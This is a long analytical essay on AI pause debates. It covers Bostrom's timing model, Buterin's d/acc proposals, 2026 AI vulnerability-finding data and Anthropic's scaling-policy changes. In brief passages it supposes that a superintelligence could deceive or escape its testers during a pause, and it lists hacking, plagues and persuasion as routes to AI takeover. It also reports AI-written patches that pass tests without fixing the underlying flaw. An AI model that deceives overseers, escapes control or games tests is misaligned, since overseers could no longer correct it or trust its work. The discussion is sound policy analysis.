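The first objection is that a pause might never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that a pause would break this momentum and make it hard to restart. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent pause baffling. She argues that if the technology is so valuable, people will not forget about it, and she compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again.

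Nuclear power fits Grace's argument poorly, because the United States never built as much of it as Nixon planned. Some conditions for ending a halt, such as broad scientific consensus, might also be impossible to meet. A few supporters want a halt to last. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, mentions efforts to "fortify" a pause so that it could continue indefinitely.

If only careful developers stopped, a halt might also hand the lead to reckless ones. Alexander hopes for a global pause lasting decades, but he opposes asking careful companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. If the race went on, he would have them use up their lead at the last moment, on alignment research with the most advanced AIs available. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop training, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody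 followed, risking only part of its lead. But the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and Irving admits that companies seldom act on such evidence.

Finally, unused computing power could build up during a halt and cause a sudden jump afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training stops for five years. Each year, the world's stock of chips doubles and researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third. There would then be 32 times as many chips, each able to do the work of 243 at the start of the halt. Developers could jump to nearly 7,800 times the effective computing power in one step, without studying any of the systems in between.

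If research stopped too, as Lifland and the MIRI researchers want, the jump would be only 32-fold. Governments could shrink it further by limiting chip production, or spread it out by raising the ceiling gradually, as in Plan A. These measures would help much less if a treaty collapsed overnight. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with its chips still in place could move fast after breaking the agreement. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but people would lose much of the AI they already use. The treaty would instead keep the chips and rely on inspectors.

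## Building quickly, then pausing before full deployment: Bostrom's timing model

If a halt lasted for decades, many of the people who agreed to it would die before it ended. Most would die of ordinary diseases, some of which superintelligence might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who has spent much of his career warning about existential risk, tries to calculate how long people alive today should be willing to wait. For a wide range of assumptions, he finds that developers should build quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, a conclusion that shocked some of his admirers.

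### The comparison with risky surgery

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass operation. He rejects some safety advocates' comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die anyway. Without the operation, the patient will probably live for some months, though the small daily risk of death adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works it brings years of better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may also make sense, provided the disease doesn't kill the patient first.

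The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from illness, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. He turns around the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observing that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies too, a line that wolajacy also uses. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he treats those deaths as a harm of delay. The cures might take years to reach everyone, but launching a year later would still bring them a year later, so a slow rollout would not make delay much less harmful.

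Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist. This is a person-affecting view, whereas an impersonal view also counts possible future people. He took the impersonal view in a well-known 2003 paper, where he argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. In the earlier example of the one-year delay, he does the calculation for Tomas in the new paper and leaves Leila's for later.

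### When launching raises life expectancy

A person with the same chance, m, of dying every year will live another 1/m years on average. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy today at 40 years, which makes the yearly risk, m₀, 2.5%. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate, m₁, is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

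Life might also be better after a launch, so let each year count for q₀ before it and q₁ after it. If nobody ever launches superintelligence, people can expect q₀/m₀ quality-weighted years. If someone launches it now, with a probability x that it kills everyone immediately, they can expect (1 − x) · q₁/m₁. The second number is larger when

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

If life after the launch is longer but no better, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It rises to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

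The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on the 1,400 years, which Bostrom admits he picked somewhat arbitrarily. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he denies that the rule shows a 97% risk is "acceptable". He wanted to answer people who suggest that even a much smaller risk would shorten the average life. The rule also compares launching now with never launching, not with launching later.

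### How long to wait

Bostrom next supposes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but some people die before it. If the launch comes after t years, the number of years a person can expect to live is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Here p₀ is the risk at the start and r is the rate at which research reduces it. (If research removes a share g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) The best moment to launch is when a little more waiting would cost as much as it gained. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero shows that this happens when the risk has fallen to

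(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below that level, people should launch at once. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, for example, the level is about 19%, so someone who starts at 20% should wait eight months, and someone who starts at 50% should wait more than nine years. The table gives Bostrom's results for several cases, with launch levels calculated from his formula.

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
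|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, but a commenter noticed that his formula gives the larger number.)

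Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an earlier launch. If research is fast, the system soon becomes safe and further delay adds little. If it is very slow, people die during the wait and the launch is hardly any safer. Research speeds in between justify the longest waits. If the initial risk is 95%, the best wait is 17 years when research removes 0.1% of the risk each year, 31 years when it removes 1%, and two years when it removes 90%. So two people could both want an early launch while one expects a risk of 1% and the other a risk above 50%. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a later model of pacing, the value of a month's pause also depends on how productive safety research is.

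Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. In it, 2.5% of people die each year, or 200 million, more than three times the number he counts. The rate is too high because people in the model are as likely to die at 20 as at 90, whereas most real deaths come late in life. The actual rate is about 0.8%. With that rate in the same formula, someone who starts with a 20% risk and expects research to remove 10% of the remaining risk each year should launch when the risk reaches about 6%, after roughly eleven years instead of eight months. Allowing for death rates to rise as today's population ages would shorten the wait somewhat, but it would still last years.

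### Discounting, quality of life and the worst-off

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, 1,400 more years are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 more years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. Someone who starts at a risk of 50% and expects research to remove 1% of it a year should wait 29 years rather than launch at once, as they would without discounting. A discount rate is largely a matter of values, so people who agree on all the facts and care only about the living could still disagree about whether to accept a 60% risk.

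Better lives after the launch raise the limit instead. With the same discount rate, it rises to 72% if they are twice as good and 94% if they are ten times as good. Further improvements change little, because by then almost all that matters is living to see them. When the difference in quality is large, discounting can instead favor launching earlier, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

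Bostrom then models people as more cautious. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, which suggests that they value extra years less once they expect to have many. He models this with estimates from health economics, along with the 3% discount and a life twice as good. Someone who starts with a 50% risk that everyone dies, and expects research to remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, then waits 8.4 years and still launches with a risk of about 21%.

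Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off usually favours speed. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a bad launch and more to gain from a good one, and many of them could die during a delay. Poor countries have younger populations, but people there still have fewer years left on average. Bostrom rejects the view, which would favour waiting, that people who reach about seventy have had a full life and gain little from living longer. One reason is a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

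This argument for speed works only if the worst-off receive the treatments. One commenter pointed out that if only billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would barely change. Another thought the model left out the possibility that superintelligence would obey a few powerful people, who could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Even if the launch succeeded technically, the result might be worse than death for the people in servitude.

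### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the model so far, safety research advances at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once there is a finished system to study. He divides the time before full deployment into two phases. In Phase 1, the system does not exist yet, so researchers have to work with weaker ones. Phase 2 lasts from the system's completion until its full deployment. During this phase, researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work, so the risk drops quickly at first. Progress slows after they have solved the easier problems.

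In one of his eight scenarios, Phase 1 lasts five years and research removes 5% of the risk a year. Once the system exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% for the following year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause after the system is ready depends on the risk at the beginning of Phase 1:

- 3.6 months if the risk was 5%
- 9.4 months if it was 20%
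- 1.3 years if it was 50%
- 5 years if it was 95%

If the decision-maker can also shorten Phase 1, doing so is often optimal in the model. In the same scenario with an initial risk of 20%, the best policy is to skip Phase 1, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before the default date. With an initial risk of 80%, the best launch date is 2.2 years after the default. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and be ready to slow down before deploying it.

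The waits in Bostrom's tables are very often exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. His recommendation of a brief pause therefore comes largely from the schedule he chose. That schedule cuts the risk roughly in half during the first 1.3 years, and he offers it as an illustration rather than a measurement. If research on the finished system stayed productive for longer, the best pause would often be longer too.

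He also assumes that all the danger from the new system comes at the moment of launch. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a superintelligence could escape or deceive its testers during the pause, in which case moving quickly to Phase 2 would only make the danger come sooner. Bostrom grants that there may be no single moment of launch and thinks his reasoning still holds if deployment is gradual. But it would not hold if having the system were about as dangerous as deploying it. Plan A instead puts the long stop before superintelligence exists.

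In another version of the model, nobody knows the true risk and researchers run tests during the pause. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so one pass proves little, but repeated failures are a strong warning. The best plan is then a rule for when to launch based on the test results, instead of a fixed launch date. In the five-year scenario described above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years because passes give people enough confidence to launch earlier. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

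### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some, such as a build-up of unused computing power, are familiar from the debate over a halt, but others are less obvious. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. Poorly designed rules could take up researchers' time with paperwork. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. And if governments ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them.

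Bostrom also explains how a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. The people who decide when to launch may always be healthy and not very old, so waiting a few decades suits them. By then, other healthy people will have replaced them, with their own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries about it more if a single company or international body controls the timing.

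The list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one, because Bostrom gives no probabilities for these harms and some of them could also happen without a pause. For instance, governments in a race have their own reasons to bring AI into the military.

Bostrom prefers an arrangement in which the leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work. This needs no new authority, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, and many of the pauses in his tables last more than a year. A leading company might manage the 3.6-month pause alone, but a longer one would require its competitors to stop as well. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

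### Life extension without superintelligence

Delay is harmful in this model because people keep dying at today's rate until the launch. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing, whether or not it came from AI, could push the best launch date back considerably. He writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years.

DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper, complained that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom only tests what would happen if one occurred. If the system is ready now, the risk is 50%, and death rates fall immediately to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to nearly 15 if people discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

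Bostrom replied that faster progress in longevity medicine would justify a slower pace, but that progress so far has been slow. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and took this as another reason to pause late. The reply also helps supporters of Plan A, because every death that weaker AIs can prevent means one fewer death from delaying superintelligence. Researchers will learn more about how much weaker AIs can help as they use current systems in medicine, so evidence could settle much of the disagreement.

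Another commenter suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it works, many deaths during a delay would not be permanent. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that present methods preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone signs up.

### Häggström's criticism and the missing generations

Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but in *Full speed ahead!* he calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He says readers will take the paper as a case for rushing, and he accuses Bostrom of planning to answer any objection by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies.

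The charge is partly fair. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he opens the online version by warning that it leaves out important factors. But he also calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that the analogy holds only if future generations don't count. In the comments, he conceded that people may quote the paper carelessly and said he had no particular talent for staying on message.

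Consent is a harder problem for the surgery comparison. A heart patient decides for himself, but a few companies or governments would be deciding for everybody. Häggström thinks they should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he is dismayed that Bostrom never mentions consent. When another critic complained that the paper leaves the decision to a social planner, Bostrom answered that an analysis can inform a decision no matter who makes it. That is true, but it leaves open who should decide. The demand for consent also applies to a long pause, since people who would die waiting for a cure may not have agreed to wait.

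Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom measures. He guesses that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, though one could test this. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive now also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of their own years leaves out. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but said that concern for ageing parents favours speed. He added that the person-affecting view is not his complete moral position, though he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixture of views.

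Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, called the premise "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments already behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than about all possible future people. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction. He said almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all those alive could live out happy lives.

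Another objection is that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, provided survivors live equally long in both cases. A commenter argued that most people would find it monstrous to accept the certain deaths, yet the risk of extinction is worse for anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues. Bostrom repeated that the model's simple rule ignores how benefits and harms are distributed. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and letting a technology go ahead.

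Habryka is right that people can reject the premise without counting future people equally. The same commenter calculated that even a little concern for future people changes the answer in Bostrom's basic model. The calculation assumed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. Someone who starts at a risk of 20% and expects research to remove 10% of it a year would then wait eleven years instead of eight months, and could still expect to live about 1,000 years. In every case in Bostrom's table, the launch came at least four years later.

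## Speeding up defences instead of slowing AI

Bostrom's timing model is about when to launch a single technology. In a 2002 paper on existential risk, he had focused more on the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

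Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool for making dangerous viruses will arrive in six years and a reliable defence in ten, leaving people vulnerable for four years. Halving the pace of all research would extend that period to eight years, and doubling it would cut the period to two. But if only defensive research went twice as fast, the defence would arrive in year five, before the threat. Speeding up all research helps a little in this example, though laws and institutions may not adapt faster just because laboratories work faster.

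Vitalik Buterin built on this idea in his November 2023 reply to Andreessen. He called his version d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. According to the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the essay won praise both from people who wanted to speed AI up and from people who feared it. In a 2024 interview with the group, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%. He said he also took the danger of a totalitarian world government seriously.

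### Two questions about a technology

Buterin wants people to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power rather than concentrate it. He thinks these aims support each other, because communities can govern themselves most easily when they can protect themselves, as the Swiss could in their mountains. Where attack is easy, he expects either constant fighting or a protector who takes permanent control.

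*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues for both defence and decentralization. Spreading powerful technology without regard to defence, as a decentralized kind of e/acc would, leaves a constant risk of catastrophe. Central control is dangerous because a central authority may itself cause the harm. Buterin's example is Covid, which may have come from government-funded research, and which the World Health Organization took years to describe as airborne.

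He also asked his followers on social media whether they would rather see one group monopolize advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. In all nine polls, which named several different monopolists, most respondents chose to wait. Nielsen points out that people who follow the founder of a decentralized currency are not a fair sample on this question.

Many of Buterin's examples concern disease. He favours cleaner indoor air, sewage monitoring to detect outbreaks early, cheap tests, and vaccines that hospitals could make locally from published recipes. None of these has to work perfectly if several are used together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person who catches a new virus would infect three others. Air filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of infected people also find out in time and stay at home, each case leads to only 0.6 new ones and the outbreak dies out.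 Without the filters, the same 60% staying at home would cut the figure only to 1.2, and the outbreak would keep growing.

For software, Buterin likes phones with a separate secure chip, browsers that keep each application away from the user's other files, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. He treats public information separately because people usually agree on who the attacker is when someone breaks into a bank account, but often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods. One of his favourite tools for public information is Community Notes, a Twitter feature that adds a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

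### What Buterin adds for superintelligence

AI safety researchers objected that these defences would take too long. They said strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that, so people would have to slow dangerous technology as well as speed up defences. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay, and admitted that the essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In 2025 he set out the rules he would support if superintelligence might be five years away.

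Buterin wanted rules that would not go out of date quickly. SB-1047, a proposed California law, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also worried about militaries. He thinks they are the most likely to build a disastrous superintelligence, and governments usually exempt them from safety laws.

His first proposal is liability, the obligation to pay for harm one causes. He would begin with the people who use an AI, since they decide what it does, and extend liability to the companies that offer or develop it, since they have more money. Like Sacks, he relies on the threat of lawsuits, which works poorly for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most what it owns,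 so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention.

Buterin's more unusual suggestion partly addresses this problem. He would also make organizations liable if an AI took over their equipment and used it to do catastrophic harm. A data centre or a biology laboratory would then have a reason to secure its machines, whether or not the AI's developer could pay. This seems harsh on owners, who would also be victims of the attack, and Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere.

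If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want a worldwide "soft pause", which would cut the available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly digital signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one country's hardware while leaving another's running.

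The effect would wear off as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, researchers would make up for a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. Efficiency might improve more slowly because researchers would have so few chips for experiments. Manufacturers would also have to install the special chips well before the emergency, and a pause would deprive people of most of the AI they had come to rely on. Any one of the three bodies could stop nearly all large-scale AI by refusing to sign, even though the plan is meant to avoid centralizing power.

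Someone who cared only about speed would want neither liability nor a pause, so Buterin's willingness to use them makes d/acc a combined position. Unlike the MIRI treaty, his pause would restrict almost nothing until someone used it. He calls both measures stopgaps because he expects that what needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years. People would have to use the time to strengthen their defences against hacking, an engineered plague and persuasion, the three ways he thinks an AI could take over.

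### Software flaws found and fixed in 2026

Whether AI helps defenders is a question of fact, and software security offers some of the best evidence so far. Researchers record known flaws in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). In mid-2026, forecasters expected about 66,000 new entries for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 by 9 November. Many of the flaws had probably existed for years, and nobody could repair them until somebody found them, so the rise does not mean that software got worse.

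In October, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 security flaws, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). The company credited AI language models with finding so many. It fixed another 1,093 in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). A year earlier, it had averaged about 100 a month. These fixes protect only customers who install them, and many companies have to test them first in case they disrupt other software.

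Attackers did not at first keep up with the rise in newly published flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a study for the security company VulnCheck, compared the first half of 2026 with the previous six months. The number of published flaws rose by 45%, but the number newly known to have been used in attacks rose by only 10%, to 495. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly the same as in earlier years. However, the median time from publication to a known attack fell from 120 days to 80.

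Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had used AI to find. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. He concluded that, for now, giving defenders better models probably helps them more than it helps attackers. The 1.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it mostly covers flaws that researchers found and reported. If an attacker uses AI to find a flaw and keeps it secret, the flaw will not appear in the data until someone notices the attack. The study also ends in June, before much of the year's rise in discoveries.

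Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how much faster software flaws can be found than fixed. Since April, the company has given selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. It also reports flaws to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and tracks those findings in a public ledger. The table shows the status of the findings on 2 November, using the breakdown in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

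| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Details not yet public | 30,617 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Listed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Total | 37,966 |

Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to the ledger, more than 200 a day, and marked 15 more as fixed, about one every four days. VulnCheck treats these figures as damning. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) replies that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products. VulnCheck itself credits Anthropic with 442 published flaws, about twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger, which also suggests that the ledger is incomplete.

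Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the company's more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and that human capacity to check them was the bottleneck. Anthropic had begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which shifts the checking to maintainers but does not reduce it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. He confirmed six, all of low severity.

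AI could also write the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to fix six flaws chosen for being serious and complex. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing how the rest of the program worked. They often repaired only some of the affected code, or added a check that passed the tests but missed the underlying cause. The researchers began in May 2026, and companies have released stronger models since, so the result may already be out of date. If later models can repair flaws reliably, much of the backlog could disappear.

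### Most AI abilities serve both sides

A model that helps maintainers find software flaws can also help thieves find them. Nielsen thinks most technologies have both defensive and offensive uses and are harder to classify than they seem. Governments with nuclear weapons, for example, have often described them as defensive. Buterin accepts that some cases will be unclear. His questions work well for an air filter, which is nearly useless as a weapon, but they do little to help a company decide whether to train a more capable general-purpose model.

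A supporter of d/acc can reply that it matters who gets a model first. Projects like Glasswing give defenders a head start, and Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic reorganized its programmes for defenders into three tiers of access in October. Software makers also have an advantage because they can repair a flaw once and send the fix to every user. But a head start helps only if defenders finish the repairs before attackers get similar models. Judging by Glasswing's public record, defenders would need much more time or many more people to do that.

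### Who would pay for defence

Safety is often a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they paid, so markets tend to supply too little of it. Microsoft can pay people to repair its products because it sells them, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers, even though large companies use their code. Nielsen gives the example of Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He complains that d/acc relies on people's values to solve this problem and never specifies how to change the market.

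Investors have put some money into defensive technology. In 2024 the startup programme Entrepreneur First invited people to found companies in the field, with an option to invest $250,000 in each. Such companies still need customers. For work that nobody can sell, Buterin has long supported quadratic funding, in which a sponsor adds money to small donations. The formula adds the square roots of all donations to a project and squares the result, so a hundred people who each give $1 direct $10,000 to the project, while one person who gives $100 directs only $100. The sponsor pays the difference and in practice often has to scale the amounts down. The formula rewards broad support, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing.

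His newer proposal, deep funding, asks a jury easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models answer thousands of similar questions, and the organizers give the most weight to the models whose answers best match the jury's. This might direct money to neglected software, but someone still has to provide it. Buterin's liability rules may be a better answer to Nielsen, because a company that would have to pay for damage done with its hijacked machines has a reason to fund the software they run on. Governments could also pay directly, as they do for other kinds of defence.

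### Whether defence can work against superintelligence

Buterin is optimistic because people repaired the ozone layer and cleaned up city air after technology had damaged them, and he expects that later technology will often fix the problems earlier technology caused. People had years to see that damage and respond, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a misaligned superintelligence would leave no time for a second attempt. It would also need to defeat only one defence. If defences against hacking, plagues and persuasion each had a 90% chance of holding, and the chances were independent, there would be only a 73% chance that all three held.

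Spreading AI among many owners might not keep any single system in check either. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the balance depends on how AI improves. If every system improves at the same steady percentage rate, one that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. But if more capable systems improve at a faster rate, the gap widens. Suppose a system twice as capable improves at twice the percentage rate. By the time the weaker system is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the one that began 10% ahead will be eleven times as capable as its rival. Barnett's hope that no AI will be strong enough to seize power would then depend on systems improving at fairly similar rates.

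Buterin does not expect ordinary defences to be enough forever. In the long run he hopes people will merge with AI through brain–computer interfaces and similar tools, so that a superintelligence would be partly human instead of a separate, more powerful being. The technology for that does not exist yet, which is one reason he might need the soft pause. Until then, defences could make an early, weaker AI easier to stop, or prevent people from using it to start a pandemic. Someone who thinks superintelligence would break through any defence could support d/acc for those reasons and still want a treaty.

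Nielsen worries that even if alignment succeeded, people could discover "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. If such recipes exist, he thinks the only sensible protection may be for nobody to discover them. Faster research would make their discovery more likely, and even defensive research might uncover them. If Buterin's own forecast about laptops is right, anyone who wanted to could soon repeat a discovery that first required a supercomputer.

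## Competing at the frontier while trying to slow it

Anthropic builds some of the most powerful general-purpose AI models while warning that such models could cause a catastrophe. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls this "a calculated bet," reasoning that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers among the leaders. In 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began asking the whole industry to slow down while Anthropic kept competing for the lead.

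Amodei has personal reasons to want AI soon. In his September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. So he takes seriously the harm from delay that Bostrom tried to measure, but he would still accept some of it.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". He means showing that a careful practice is affordable, so that rivals come under pressure to copy it, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Amodei explained in November that much of the pressure comes from hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists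 sometimes have the same effect.

Laws can spread a practice further. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and say these frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is good evidence that other companies and lawmakers can follow one company's example, but weaker evidence that AI became safer, because a company can publish a framework that requires little of it.

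Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension, has made many mistakes, and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Whether Anthropic has done more good than harm depends on how much its example reduces risk and how much it speeds up the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI on today's schedule would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that Anthropic's example cuts this to 15%. Suppose also that each extra year of safety research would have removed a tenth of the remaining risk. If Anthropic has brought dangerous systems forward by one year, the risk without it would have been 18%, and the company has made the world safer. If it has brought them forward by three years, the risk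 without it would have been 14.6%, and the company has done slight harm. Both effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks it is a bad trade because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could therefore drop back a little and keep much of the benefit. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic, but worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want.

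### Promises to stop

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safety measures each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the measures in place before its models reached the next level. The policy always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to let itself lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Many people still took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

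On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the overall risk depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The policy now lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit" to following alone. The ambitious set now includes security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, which was previously a requirement for a future level.

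Jared Kaplan, the co-founder responsible for the policy, defended the change in an interview for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. He had hoped the early pledges would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had come. He said a company that simply stopped training would not have "any real credibility to talk about risks at all". Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued that if reaching a threshold could force a company to stop, its staff have a reason to conclude that their models have not reached it.

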